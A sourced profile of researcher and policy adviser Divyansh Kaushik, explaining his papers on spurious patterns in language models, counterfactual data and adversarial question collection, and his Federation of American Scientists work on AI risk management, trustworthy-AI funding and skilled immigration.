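# Divyansh Kaushik: from language-model research at Carnegie Mellon to AI and national-security policy

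## His career in outline

Divyansh Kaushik advises technology companies on artificial intelligence and national security. He is a vice president at Beacon Global Strategies, an advisory firm in Washington, and previously worked on technology policy at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit. He spent about five years at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh studying how computers process human language, and published machine-learning research at the field's main conferences before he took a job in AI policy.

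### Carnegie Mellon

Kaushik studied computer science at the Thapar Institute of Engineering and Technology in India from 2013 to 2017, according to The Org, a website that compiles career profiles. He then moved to Carnegie Mellon's Language Technologies Institute, a department of the School of Computer Science whose researchers work on problems such as machine translation, speech recognition and question answering. He took a master's degree there and stayed for a PhD.

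Sources differ on when he finished. Carnegie Mellon University's alumni profile, *Divyansh Kaushik*, lists 2019 and 2022 beside his name, which fit the master's and the doctorate. The profile from the Siebel Scholars Foundation, which gives awards to graduate students, lists 2023 (Siebel Scholars' *Divyansh Kaushik*). The university is the better authority on its own degrees, and 2023 refers to the foundation's award "Class of 2023", which included him and was announced in September 2022 (Siebel Scholars 2022). The foundation also lists his subject as computer science, but his employer's staff biography, Beacon Global Strategies' *Dr. Divyansh Kaushik*, lists "Language and Information Technologies", which matches the department where he studied.

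Eduard Hovy and Zachary Lipton supervised Kaushik's PhD, according to a biography he wrote as a student for Underline (*Divyansh Kaushik*), a site that hosts recordings of conference talks. Lipton's research group, the ACMI Lab, lists eight papers by Kaushik from 2018 to 2022, seven of them co-written with Lipton. Six of the eight appeared at major conferences, one was a workshop paper, and the last was a 2022 preprint with Lipton and the philosopher Alex John London.

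As a student, Kaushik said he was exploring how human feedback could make language-processing systems more robust, meaning less likely to fail on text unlike the text they learned from. A later Federation of American Scientists profile, *Divyansh Kaushik*, describes the research more grandly, as work on reliable AI systems that "align with human values". His earlier description fits the papers better, because they deal with flaws in datasets and with what people can contribute when they write or label the data.

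During his PhD, Kaushik was a visiting researcher at Facebook AI from May to December 2020 and a visiting applied scientist at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, from May to November 2021. The exact months come only from The Org, a third party, so they are less certain than the degree dates. His ties to the two companies are easier to believe, since his student biography lists Amazon and Facebook AI among the backers of his research, along with the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers.

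He also lobbied Congress as a student, though on other subjects. In autumn 2018, while still in the master's program, he joined four other Carnegie Mellon graduate students on a five-day trip to Washington, which one of them described in Carnegie Mellon University's *GSA Goes to Capitol Hill* (2018). A speaker at the training sessions told them that fewer than 3% of members of Congress had a background in science or engineering. The group then met with the offices of nine members. They discussed students who could not afford enough food in seven of the meetings, federal research funding in six, and the renewal of student visas from inside the United States in four, but artificial intelligence was not on the agenda for any of the meetings.

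By the following summer he was vice president of external affairs for the university's Graduate Student Assembly. In *GSA Letters to US Congress*, Kaushik (2019) set out the assembly's requests on mental health, hunger and sexual harassment, and complained that a federal report on hungry students never mentioned graduate students. He evidently kept up his contact with Congress, joking in his student biography that he could be found "roaming the halls of Capitol Hill" when not doing research.

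One lasting product of this advocacy may be the Graduate Research and Development (GRAD) Caucus, a bipartisan group of House members interested in graduate researchers. FAS, Siebel Scholars and the ACMI Lab all credit Kaushik with "a key role" in establishing it, but in nearly identical wording, so they probably copied one biography and count as one source. The caucus's *Frequently Asked Questions* names only the four representatives who chaired it. One of them was Mike Doyle, a Pennsylvania Democrat whose office the Carnegie Mellon students had visited in 2018. That visit makes the claim plausible but doesn't show how much Kaushik did.

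### The Federation of American Scientists and after

Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded FAS in 1945. Its staff now write proposals on science and technology policy, from nuclear weapons to AI, and try to persuade Congress and federal agencies to adopt them. Kaushik joined as a fellow in 2022 and became associate director for emerging technologies and national security in 2023, according to Beacon Global Strategies. He worked on AI research funding, technical standards, the immigration of scientists and engineers, and research security, or measures to stop foreign governments from improperly obtaining research results, data or technology.

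Kaushik seems to have been finishing his doctorate and starting his policy job in Washington at about the same time. His earliest publication on the FAS site is dated August 3, 2022, seven weeks before Siebel Scholars announced an award meant for a student's final year.

He left for Beacon in 2024. Beacon Global Strategies (2024) announced on June 6 that he had recently joined as a vice president, working in its Global Technology Practice under Klon Kitchen, a managing director. Carnegie Mellon called him a vice president there when it honored him in 2025, and nothing suggests his title has changed since. Beacon's website still listed him among its staff in late 2026.

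Beacon's announcement also listed three outside affiliations. One was a senior fellowship at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), so he kept a connection there after giving up his staff job. Beacon's staff biography still lists the fellowship, but FAS now describes him as "a former Senior Fellow" on a page whose heading still gives the old title. The fellowship has presumably ended, since FAS is the better source on who its fellows are.

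Beacon also lists him as a non-resident senior fellow at American Policy Ventures, a US policy organization. Non-resident fellows are outside associates without regular staff posts. He is also on the advisory council of the Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy at Purdue University in Indiana, a role The Org dates from 2023. The institute is named after Keith Krach, a former under secretary of state, and works on technology's role in American foreign policy. The council gives the institute outside advice and does not run it, so this is not a staff job either.

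### Awards

The honor his biographies mention most prominently is a "Best Paper award" from Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing, a 2018 conference in Brussels. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) examined whether popular tests of machine reading really required reading. The award was almost certainly for best short paper, a separate category from full-length work.

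The proceedings of the *2018 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2018) indicate that Kaushik and Lipton's paper won the award for best short paper. The organizers chose two best long papers, one best short paper and one best resource paper, a category for datasets and tools. The closing awards session had four papers. Three had eighteen minutes each, the conference's usual slot for a long paper, while Kaushik and Lipton had twelve, the usual slot for a short one. Their paper is six pages, which is also the right length for a short paper. The award was a real distinction, since researchers had submitted 855 short papers, of which the conference accepted 198 and considered five for the prize. Beacon refers to "Best Paper awards" in the plural, but Siebel Scholars mentions only this one.

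His other awards mostly paid for his education. The Narotam Sekhsaria Foundation's profile, *Divyansh Kaushik*, records a scholarship for his master's degree, and he held an Amazon Graduate Research Fellowship during his PhD. The Siebel award gave him $35,000. Eighty-three students received it that year, five of them from Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science. The university's 2025 "Tartans on the Rise" honor instead recognizes what he has done as an alumnus.

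### Some machine-learning terms

A reader needs a few ideas from machine learning to follow his papers. The most basic is the classifier, a program that assigns each input one label from a fixed list. Given a film review, it might output "positive" or "negative". To build one, programmers collect reviews that already have the correct labels, called the training data, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the program until its outputs match those labels as often as possible.

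The simplest kind of classifier gives every word a number called a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero. Training would give "superb" a high weight and "tedious" a negative one. Neural networks combine words in much more complicated ways, but the aim of training is the same. A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict words in a large body of text. Researchers can then turn it into a classifier by training it further on labeled examples.

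A classifier may score well on its training data because it has, in effect, memorized the answers. Researchers therefore hold back some labeled examples, called test data, and measure the classifier's accuracy, which is the share of those examples it gets right. A dataset that many research groups use to compare their systems is called a benchmark.

Training and test data usually come from the same source and have the same quirks. On a review site whose users dislike horror films, for example, 80 of every 100 reviews containing the word "horror" might be negative. The word predicts the label, but it isn't what makes a review negative, since someone who loved the film would use it too. A feature that predicts the label in a dataset without being what makes the label correct is called a spurious pattern. A classifier that outputs "negative" whenever the word appears will be right about 80%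 of the time on such reviews in both the training and test data, so its reliance on the word won't show up in the test score.

On a forum for horror fans, 80 of every 100 reviews with the word are positive, so the same classifier's accuracy on them falls to about 20%. The forum's reviews are out-of-domain data, meaning test data from a different source than the training data. Researchers use such data to see whether what a model learned carries over.

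Accuracy can also fall because the new text contains unfamiliar words or is harder to judge, so a drop does not by itself prove that a spurious pattern caused it. A good result on one new source also does not guarantee a good result on the next, where the word "horror" may be harmless and some other accidental pattern in the data may matter more.

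## Research on language models that learn the wrong patterns

Between 2018 and 2021, Kaushik co-wrote four papers about models that get correct answers by relying on the wrong patterns. He and his co-authors checked whether models used the text they were given, tested two ways for people to write better training data, and developed a theory of why one of them might help.

### Passing a reading test without reading

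A reading-comprehension benchmark consists of passages, questions about them and the correct answers. A model should need both the passage and the question to answer correctly. Kaushik and Lipton noticed that papers introducing such benchmarks often didn't report how well a model could do with only one of the two, so they checked five popular benchmarks. They removed the question by giving each passage a random question while keeping the original answer, and removed the passage by swapping in a random one. For models that have to pick their answer out of the passage, they scattered the possible answers among random words.

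bAbI came out badly. It is a set of 20 tasks whose makers generated the texts from templates, with a vocabulary of only about 150 words. Without the question, models still got more than half the answers right on 14 of the 20 tasks, and on one task they got all of them. In the Children's Book Test, a model reads 20 sentences from a children's book and fills in a word missing from the 21st. When the missing word was a verb, one model scored 55.7% without the 20 sentences and 52.5% with them.

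The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) was much better at requiring models to use both the question and the passage. It has over 100,000 questions about short passages, written by crowdworkers, who are people paid to do small tasks online. Researchers usually score SQuAD answers with F1, which gives partial credit. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's answer that belongs to the correct answer and the share of the correct answer that the model included. One leading model's F1 score fell from 79.1 to 14.8 without the question and to 4.0 without the passage.

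The score of 4.0 means little, since a model that has to find its answer among random words can hardly do better. The score of 14.8 is better evidence that the questions in SQuAD matter. But this kind of test can't detect when a model needs both the question and the passage and still takes a shortcut, such as choosing the phrase closest to words from the question. Kaushik and Lipton also suspected that the field's incentives were part of the problem, because a paper introducing a dataset may have a better chance of acceptance if it leaves out unflattering results.

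### Counterfactually augmented data

Spurious patterns are easier to find than to remove because, statistically, they do predict the label. *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) borrowed a definition from the study of causality. Roughly, a feature is spurious if changing it would not change the correct label. For example, replacing "horror" with "comedy" in a scathing review leaves the review negative.

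The researchers had no software that could reliably make such changes to a text, so they hired crowdworkers. They gave each worker a film review from IMDb and asked them to edit it so that the opposite label became correct, keep it coherent, and make no unnecessary changes. Some workers put sarcastic quotation marks around praise. One changed "worst ever scenes" to "wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. The researchers inspected every edited review, rejected about 2%, and kept 2,440 pairs of original and edited reviews. The originals and edited copies together are called counterfactually augmented data.

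In the earlier example, 80 of 100 reviews containing "horror" are negative. The workers can reverse a reviewer's opinion without removing the word, so they leave it in. Their edited copies are 80 positive reviews and 20 negative ones, all containing "horror". In the combined set, the word appears in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, so it no longer predicts whether a review is positive or negative.

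One of their models was an LSTM, a neural network that processes text word by word. After training on 1,707 original reviews, it labeled 79.3% of the original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of the edited ones, and guessing would get 50%. After training on both original and edited reviews, it reached 81.7% on the originals (81.5% in the paper's results table) and 92.0% on the edited ones. When they instead doubled the number of original reviews, it scored only 59.6% on the edited ones, so the improvement came from the edits and not from having more data.

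The 92% probably overstates how well the method works. Workers recruited in the same way wrote the edited reviews for both training and testing, and they may have had habits that the model learned. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, could learn to tell edited reviews from originals 77% of the time.

Data from outside the training domain is a fairer test. On Amazon product reviews, the LSTM scored 65.9% after training on originals alone and 82.7% after training on the same number of examples from a mixture of originals and edits. BERT gained less, going from 80.0% to 85.1%. On Yelp reviews and Twitter posts, the edits helped all five models that the researchers tested. The only loss was a small one, for one model on the Amazon reviews.

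They repeated the experiment with natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Earlier research had found that models could often predict the label from the second sentence alone. Workers therefore edited one sentence in a pair at a time, so that the other sentence appeared unchanged with different labels. When BERT was trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs, it got 44.6% right on pairs whose first sentence workers had edited. When edited pairs made up most of a training set of the same size, it got 64.6% right, but its score on ordinary pairs dropped from 77.8% to 73.5%.

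### A theory of why the edits help

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, tried to explain these results with a much simpler case, in which everything is a number and all the relationships are linear:

x1 = b·z + noise

x2 = c·z + noise

y = a·x1 + noise

Here y is the label, x1 is the feature that determines it, x2 is a feature that doesn't, and z is a hidden cause of both features. For film reviews, x1 might be how warmly the reviewer writes, and x2 might be how often the word "romantic" appears. If expensive films are both better and more romantic, z might be the film's budget.

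Linear regression finds the weights on x1 and x2 that best predict y. Write Var for how much a quantity varies and Cov for how much two quantities vary together. The weight on x1 is then

[Var(x2)·Cov(x1, y) − Cov(x1, x2)·Cov(x2, y)] / [Var(x1)·Var(x2) − Cov(x1, x2)²]

and swapping x1 and x2 gives the weight on x2.

If a, b, c and the variances of z and of each noise term all equal 1, both features have variance 2, with 1 from z and 1 from the noise. The covariance between the features is 1. The covariance with y is 2 for x1 and 1 for x2. So the weight on x1 is (2·2 − 1·1)/(2·2 − 1) = 1, and the weight on x2 is (2·1 − 1·2)/(2·2 − 1) = 0. The weight on x2 is zero even though x2 is correlated with the label, because x2 adds no useful information once x1 is known.

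That changes if the regression has only an inexact measurement of x1. Measurement noise of variance 1 raises the variance of x1 to 3 and leaves the covariances the same, so the weights become (2·2 − 1·1)/(3·2 − 1) = 0.6 and (3·1 − 1·2)/(3·2 − 1) = 0.2. The regression now relies partly on x2, which gives some information about z and therefore about the true value of x1. On new data where x2 is no longer correlated with y, that weight of 0.2 produces errors. Adding the same amount of noise to x2 as well shifts weight back toward x1, giving 0.625 and 0.125.

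A neural network that learns from limited data represents the meaning of a film review imperfectly, and Kaushik and colleagues argued that this has an effect similar to measuring x1 inexactly. Editing would then help because the worker changes x1 and leaves x2 alone, which removes the correlation between x2 and the label. As a result, x2 gets no weight even if x1 is measured poorly.

They also considered a version where the label causes the features, as a reviewer's opinion causes the words in the review. In that version, x2 gets some weight even with perfect measurement, and editing still removes that weight. They acknowledged that all of this was speculative and that real text is far more complex than two numbers.

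However, the theory predicts that if the words workers edited correspond to x1, replacing them with random words in the training data should especially hurt performance out of domain. Replacing the unedited words should do less damage there, and might even help. Kaushik and colleagues tried both with a linear classifier that had scored 87.8% on IMDb reviews and 79.9% on Yelp reviews. Randomizing the edited words lowered its score by about 11 points on IMDb and 28.7 on Yelp. Randomizing the unedited words lowered the IMDb score by about 10 points but raised the Yelp score by 1.5.

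BERT matches the prediction less closely. Its Yelp score fell by 31.4 points when the researchers randomized the edited words and by 13.6 when they randomized the others, so the unedited words were still of some use to it. The difference is still notable, because a film review usually has far more unedited words than edited ones. When the researchers used two standard software techniques to choose the important words, the pattern didn't appear.

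The paper also gives a more cautious estimate of how much editing helps. The earlier out-of-domain test sets had unequal numbers of positive and negative reviews, and the team balanced them for this paper. In the new results on Amazon reviews, the advantage of edited data fell from almost 16 points to about 4 for naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on word counts, and from 5 points to 3 for BERT. On Twitter, however, the advantage for BERT grew.

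### Incomplete edits, and machines as editors

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, pointed to a weakness in the instruction to change as little as possible. A label can usually be reversed in more than one way, but a worker needs only one, and a real feature that nobody edits can't be told apart from a spurious one in the data. In one of their examples, the first sentence mentions two children eating a pizza and the second says the two children are eating something. A worker can create a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking" or "two" to "three". If everyone changes the verb, the number appears equally often with both labels, and the model learns to ignore numbers.

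Joshi and He proved, for a linear model much like Kaushik's, that edits covering too little of the real signal can make a model perform worse than no edits at all. They then looked for this problem in the inference data that Kaushik's workers had written. They sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa, a version of BERT with more training, on one type at a time. After training on pairs in which workers had only inserted words, RoBERTa got 79.3% right on other insertions and 55.0% right on pairs that differed by a negation. A model trained on unedited data got 69.3% right on the negation pairs.

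Mixing several types of edit had limited benefits. On pairs from a different benchmark, edited data beat unedited data when there were fewer than about 2,000 training examples, but lost its advantage beyond that. Stronger models also benefited less. On that benchmark, edited data made almost no difference to BERT and lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 73.8% to 70.0%. Editing also strengthened one spurious pattern, since sentences containing words like "not" were more often contradictions in the edited data than in the original.

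This is a serious objection to the method as a general remedy. It applies less to the film-review results, because Joshi and He tested inference and question answering, not reviews. A reviewer's opinion tends to show in many places, so a worker reversing it has to change most of them, and incomplete edits are probably rarer. Kaushik's later work is consistent with this. In *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift*, which he co-wrote, Katakkar, Yoo and colleagues (2022) had people highlight the relevant words instead of rewriting them. That improved out-of-domain results for sentiment but not for inference. Joshi and He thanked Kaushik for his feedback and presented their analysis as a complement to his.

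They also suggested letting language models write more varied edits and paying people only to label them. In 2020 machines were poor at writing such edits. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues had tried four programs that reverse the sentiment of a text. On Amazon reviews, BERT was less accurate when trained with edits from any of these programs (78.4% at best) than when trained on the original reviews alone (80.0%). Human edits raised its accuracy to 83.3%.

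A few years later, the gap between human and automated edits had narrowed. Indira Sen, Mattia Samory and colleagues compared edits by people, ChatGPT and two other language models as training data for classifiers that detect hateful content. Human edits still worked best, but ChatGPT's came a close second. The automated edits did worse largely because they often changed too little to reverse the label. Language models have improved a lot since then, so paying people to write the edits is presumably harder to justify now. Joshi and He's objection would still apply to a model that keeps making the same few kinds of edit.

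### Trying to fool the model

Meanwhile, many researchers were trying adversarial data collection, in which people write examples while a model answers live and earn a reward for each one it gets wrong. They hoped that training on such examples would make models rely less on shortcuts. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues tested this in a randomized experiment, reported in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021). Two of the four authors worked at Facebook AI, where Kaushik had been a visiting researcher.

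They assigned crowdworkers at random to three groups. Everyone wrote questions about the same pool of passages, taken from the openings of Wikipedia articles, and earned 75 cents for each set of five. One group worked without a model. The others wrote questions against either BERT or a similar model, ELECTRA, and earned 15 cents extra for every question the model answered wrongly, which could double their pay. Including pilots and checking, the study involved 984 workers, lasted seven months and cost about $50,000.

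To make the training sets comparable, the researchers used the same passages in each set, with the same number of questions about each passage. If two of a worker's five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, those two went into one set. Two questions picked at random from the same five went into another, and two from the group without a model went into a third.

Training on adversarial questions generally helped on other adversarial tests. On the hardest one, RoBERTa got 21.9% of answers exactly right after training on questions that had fooled BERT, and 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. On 12 out-of-domain datasets, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. BERT did significantly better with ordinary questions on nine of them, and by more than 10 points on six. On a set of biomedical questions, it got 35.1% right after training on ordinary questions and 23.5% after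 training on the ones that had fooled it.

The main exception was DROP, a benchmark that requires arithmetic and other reasoning about a passage. RoBERTa scored 34.1% on it after training on questions that had fooled BERT and 24.4% after training on ordinary ones. But the makers of DROP had also collected their questions adversarially, so this fits the general result.

Training on a random selection of the adversarial groups' questions usually worked better than training on only those that had fooled the model, probably because workers discovered what the model was bad at and kept asking about it. Only 50 of 1,130 questions that had fooled BERT began with "when", compared with 148 of 1,130 ordinary questions, probably because BERT was good at finding dates. Training on the questions that fooled BERT therefore gives a model a distorted sample of what people ask.

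The random assignment makes this the strongest evidence in the four papers. But it covers only one round of data collection, and other researchers had reported progress when they retrained the model and let people attack it again. The disadvantage also shrank when Kaushik and colleagues added the adversarial questions to a larger set of existing ones instead of using them alone. As one remedy, they proposed having workers edit an existing question until the model failed, which would bring the method closer to counterfactual editing.

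### Robustness or alignment

As a student, Kaushik described his research as a way to make language systems more robust, while his later FAS biography linked it to human values. The later description can be defended. In their 2020 paper, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues connected spurious patterns to unfairness, citing a hiring model that relied on gender and a medical one that relied on race. Someone who thinks a job should go to the best-qualified applicant will believe that such a hiring model violates a value as well as being inaccurate. Much alignment research also deals with a similar problem, in which what a system learns matches what people want during training but not later.

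The workers in these studies supplied knowledge of what makes a review positive or an answer correct, but weren't asked about their values. The researchers measured how often classifiers and question-answering models gave the right label or answer. Those models had no goals of their own and didn't take open-ended instructions, so the experiments couldn't show whether a more capable system would do what people want.

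## Policy work at the Federation of American Scientists

Kaushik's experiments depended on crowdworkers, and his last paper with Lipton considered when federal rules should count such workers as research subjects. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2023) argued in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* that many of them are really temporary research staff. They released a first version in 2022 and revised it after Kaushik moved to FAS, where he wrote mostly about AI safety, immigration and competition with China.

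### Research subjects or research staff

The Common Rule is the US federal regulation that sets out when research involving human subjects needs ethics review. It binds institutions that accept federal research money or agree to follow the rule. A committee called an institutional review board reviews the studies and must confirm any exemption, so researchers can't exempt themselves. Only 14 of the 703 papers that used crowdworkers at three leading language research conferences between 2015 and 2020 described a review or an exemption.

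The rule defines a human subject as a living person "about whom" a researcher obtains information, for instance by interacting with them, and then uses, studies or analyzes it. A blood-pressure reading is about the patient, but when a crowdworker marks the nouns in a sentence, the information is about the sentence, even though it comes from the worker. Kaushik and his co-authors concluded that only information about a person makes that person a human subject.

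By that test, the people who tried to fool BERT in one of Kaushik's own crowdsourcing projects were subjects, because the researchers assigned them to groups at random and studied how the groups' questions differed. The people who edited film reviews in another project were not, because the researchers used their edits to train and test models and drew no conclusions about the workers.

Kaushik and colleagues argued for treating the editors as staff by comparing them with another research team, whose members had made the same kind of edits themselves. If the task is the same, they reasoned, its classification shouldn't depend on who does it, so the researchers and the crowdworkers are either all subjects or all staff. Nobody thinks that researchers who edit reviews are experimenting on themselves. And if supplying information for a study were enough to make someone a subject, the members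 of every research team would be subjects too, which is absurd.

They also found a loophole that may let two teams skip a review that a single team would need for the same work. Suppose one team pays people to write questions, analyzes only the questions, and publishes them with an anonymous number for each writer. It may not need a review, because it didn't study the writers. A second team that downloads the data and studies the writers may not need one either, because it never dealt with them and can't identify them. Researchers have done this second kind of study, using published datasets to train models that predict which worker wrote each text.

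Removing names protects workers from some misuse of their data, but it doesn't ensure that the first team treated them well. Their treatment matters more when the work is unpleasant, such as provoking a chatbot into unsafe replies. The authors therefore proposed that the definition cover a researcher who "uses, studies, analyzes, or releases" the information. They admitted that a team could still split its work into two applications without publishing anything, so they also wanted boards to review related studies together. But researchers would then have to predict their questions, and in machine learning they often think of them only after seeing the data.

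The main difficulty is that the distinction between data about workers and data from them may not hold. If software can tell who wrote a text, the text contains information about its writer, whatever the researchers meant to study. The proposed amendment makes this worse because it would require review before the release of any dataset that others could use to ask questions about the workers, and a great many datasets fit that description. In practice, the amendment could come close to treating all crowdworkers as human subjects, a view Kaushik and his coauthors rejected. They would leave crowdworkers who are not human subjects to employment law, but platforms usually treat crowdworkers as independent contractors, who have few of its protections.

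The last overhaul of the Common Rule took effect in 2018. As of early 2025, the government had not added "releases" to the definition.

### AI safety and trust

FAS lists twelve publications on Kaushik's profile, the last from October 2023. Several use "we" throughout, so he probably had co-authors on some of them.

In May 2023, Kaushik compared OpenAI's precautions for GPT-4 with the AI Risk Management Framework in the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI's Efforts To Make GPT-4 "Safer" Stack Up*. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that March as its most advanced model. The framework is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards. Developers who follow it "map" the risks of a system in its setting, "measure" them, "manage" them, and "govern" the whole process through a sound organizational culture.

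OpenAI had chosen areas of risk to investigate, brought in more than 50 outside experts to look for harmful behavior, and used human ratings to train the model to avoid much of what they found. Those steps roughly correspond to mapping, measuring and managing. The comparison didn't assess how OpenAI governed itself, which would have been hard to judge from outside.

The comparison exposed weaknesses in both the framework and OpenAI's precautions. NIST advised developers to evaluate the costs of failure "regularly", without specifying how often or what cost would be too high. It also advised them to check that a system achieves its intended purpose, which is hard for a model that people use for almost anything. A company could follow all this advice and still release whatever it considered safe enough. FAS wanted Congress to give NIST more money and NIST to develop concrete measures and voluntary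 facilities for testing advanced models.

In July 2024, NIST published a more specific companion to the framework, covering generative AI. Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* reproduces an abridged version. Like the framework, the companion is voluntary, and it doesn't set a level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model.

By July 2023 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) was asking for compulsory rules. *Six Policy Ideas for the National AI Strategy*, a summary of FAS's advice to the White House, began by proposing a risk assessment for every frontier model before release. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce this requirement under its power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. The commission mostly uses that power against companies that have already done something wrong, so a general duty to test products before release might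 well need a new law.

FAS also wanted to require risk management for AI projects with federal funding and to extend the government's security program for cloud services to AI. It proposed that the Department of Homeland Security keep a database of AI failures and misuse, with voluntary reporting. It also called for more money for research on trustworthy AI and easier visa waivers for AI researchers.

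President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, was weaker on the first point. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but didn't make release depend on the results. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. In autumn 2026 the Federation of American Scientists was still publishing proposals for independent assessment of AI systems, and one of its writers complained that voluntary commitments had produced "no enforceable accountability".

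### Counting the money for trustworthy AI

The request for more research money was based on a count that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published in full two months later, in *Trust Issues* (2023). The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, had no overall figure for its spending on trustworthy AI. The authors searched the grants of NSF's computer-science directorate for terms such as "machine learning" and found about 1,000 grants for each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022. They drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts of all 500, and sorted the grants by main purpose.

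Four purposes counted as trustworthy AI: making systems robust, explaining their outputs, reducing unfair bias and protecting privacy. Together they received about 10% to 15% of AI funding each year, or about 18% if secondary purposes were also counted. Robustness received about 6%, and explanation and fairness about 2% each. Privacy rose from under 1% in 2018 to over 6% in 2022. NSF programs devoted to trustworthy AI cost about $20 million a year, out of nearly $800 million for AI research.

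The overall estimate is useful, but the smaller figures are unreliable. If all 100 grants in a year's sample had concerned AI, 2% of the money would be about two grants of average size. Many of the 100 had nothing to do with AI, so the real number would be smaller still, and one large grant could change the result. The authors also reported no trend in the total, which is hard to reconcile with a steep rise in privacy funding and flat funding for the rest. They warned that the categories were matters of judgment and the estimates inexact.

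Their example of a robustness project was giving a model training data from which it learns useful patterns instead of spurious ones. That describes Kaushik's doctoral research, so he was asking for more money for his old field. This doesn't make the argument wrong, and he knew the work well. They argued for public funding on the grounds that companies may neglect research whose benefits they can't keep to themselves.

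The report recommended larger dedicated programs and that NSF require applicants to explain how their AI projects would contribute to trustworthiness. NSF has kept funding such work. In May 2023, NSF and NIST put $20 million into TRAILS, an institute for trustworthy AI, according to the institute (TRAILS, 2025). *$515K in Seed Grants Awarded by UMD-led Coalition for Trustworthy AI Research* (Ventsias, 2026) reported that it was still awarding grants in August 2026. But the institute began before the FAS count, and its survival doesn't show that trustworthy AI now receives a larger share of the money.

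### Bringing researchers in and letting them stay

Three of the twelve publications on Kaushik's FAS profile are about visas. His clearest success, or at least the closest match between a proposal and a later decision, concerned a little-known State Department list.

Many visiting researchers enter the United States on J-1 exchange visas. Those whose country and field are both on the Exchange Visitor Skills List must go home for two years before they can apply for permanent residence or certain work visas, a rule meant to help poorer countries keep skilled people. Kaushik and Sykes (2023) objected in *State Department Must Urgently Update the Exchange Visitor Skills List* that the State Department had last revised the list in 2009 and that it still included computer science for China. The United States was therefore training Chinese scientists and then requiring them to take their skills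 to Chinese companies and laboratories.

They cited an Australian estimate that China led in 37 of 44 important technologies. The estimate measures research output, so it doesn't show that China makes better products. They also wrote as if the rule covered Chinese students in general, although it doesn't apply to F-1 visas, which most foreign students have. Still, they were right on the basic point that China no longer resembled the kind of country the rule was meant to help.

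In October 2023, Biden ordered the State Department to consider revising the Exchange Visitor Skills List, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Executive Order Spurs New Look at Exchange Visa Skills List* (2024) confirmed in March 2024 that work was under way. The Department of State's *Public Notice of Revised Exchange Visitor Skills List* (2024), published that December, kept the old fields but changed how countries are chosen. A country now stays on the list if its income per person, adjusted for local prices, is below $7,500. Countries between $7,500 and $15,000 stay on if they are small or have lost many people to emigration.

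China, India, Brazil and South Korea came off the list, according to the University of Colorado Boulder's *Updated Exchange Visitor Skills List released* (2024). The change also freed people who had come under the old list, and the department plans to review the new one every three years. Kaushik and Sykes had asked for regular, data-based updates, so they got most of what they wanted. But they had based their argument on competition with China, while the department used a general test of economic development. Nothing in its notice indicates that FAS influenced the decision.

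The list was one of many visa provisions in Biden's order. In *Unlocking American Competitiveness*, which the Federation of American Scientists published the day Biden signed the order, Kaushik estimated whom the provisions might help. One provision would let students and researchers renew their visas without leaving the country, a change that he and other Carnegie Mellon students had lobbied for in 2018. He estimated that it might benefit almost 450,000 international students, about half the total. That is an upper limit, because it includes every international student in science and engineering, whether or not they would need to renew.

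Another provision of Biden's order concerned Schedule A, a list of occupations that the Labor Department has found to be short of workers. Employers hiring for these occupations can sponsor someone for permanent residence (a green card) without first testing the job market, which took about 300 days on average. The department hadn't changed the main part of the list since 1991. The order only told it to ask the public for information, which Kaushik called a first step toward an update.

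He also suggested steps beyond the order's specific instructions. The government could admit leading AI researchers under its power to let people in for a "significant public benefit". It could also reissue green cards left unused because of administrative errors. The precedent was the government's recovery of more than 140,000 visas after it wrongly counted Cuban refugees against a regional limit.

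All this depended on officials, and a later president could reverse it. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, argued in *Beyond the AI Executive Order* that an order can achieve only "marginal change" without new immigration laws. When Trump replaced Biden's order, he told agencies to look for actions taken under it that conflicted with his own policy, according to the American Immigration Lawyers Association. Brookings pointed out in *Trump's immigration policies may threaten American AI leadership* that Trump's order didn't mention looser immigration rules.

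### The case for choosing by salary

After leaving FAS's staff, Kaushik returned to the subject in *Reforming Skilled Immigration for an Era of Great Power Competition* (*American Affairs*, Winter 2024). The essay's main argument is that countries trying to catch up in an industry need people who already have experience in it, because some know-how can't be written down. A factory manager learns from thousands of mistakes, and nobody can get that experience from a patent or a manual. After the Second World War, for example, American efforts to collect German technical documents achieved little, but the German scientists whom the government brought over helped build the aerospace industry.

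The essay argued that the United States subsidizes chip factories and restricts exports to China while turning away people it needs. The country issues 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, and more than half go to workers' family members. People born in any one country can receive no more than 7% of them, so applicants from India wait for decades. The essay proposed abolishing the country limits, updating Schedule A and creating a green card for people who consistently earn very high salaries.

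It also proposed changing the H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers. The government chose among applicants by lottery, and outsourcing and staffing firms received nearly half of the new visas. Kaushik wanted to give priority to applicants with the highest salary offers, with some allowance for recent graduates, and to let visa holders change jobs easily.

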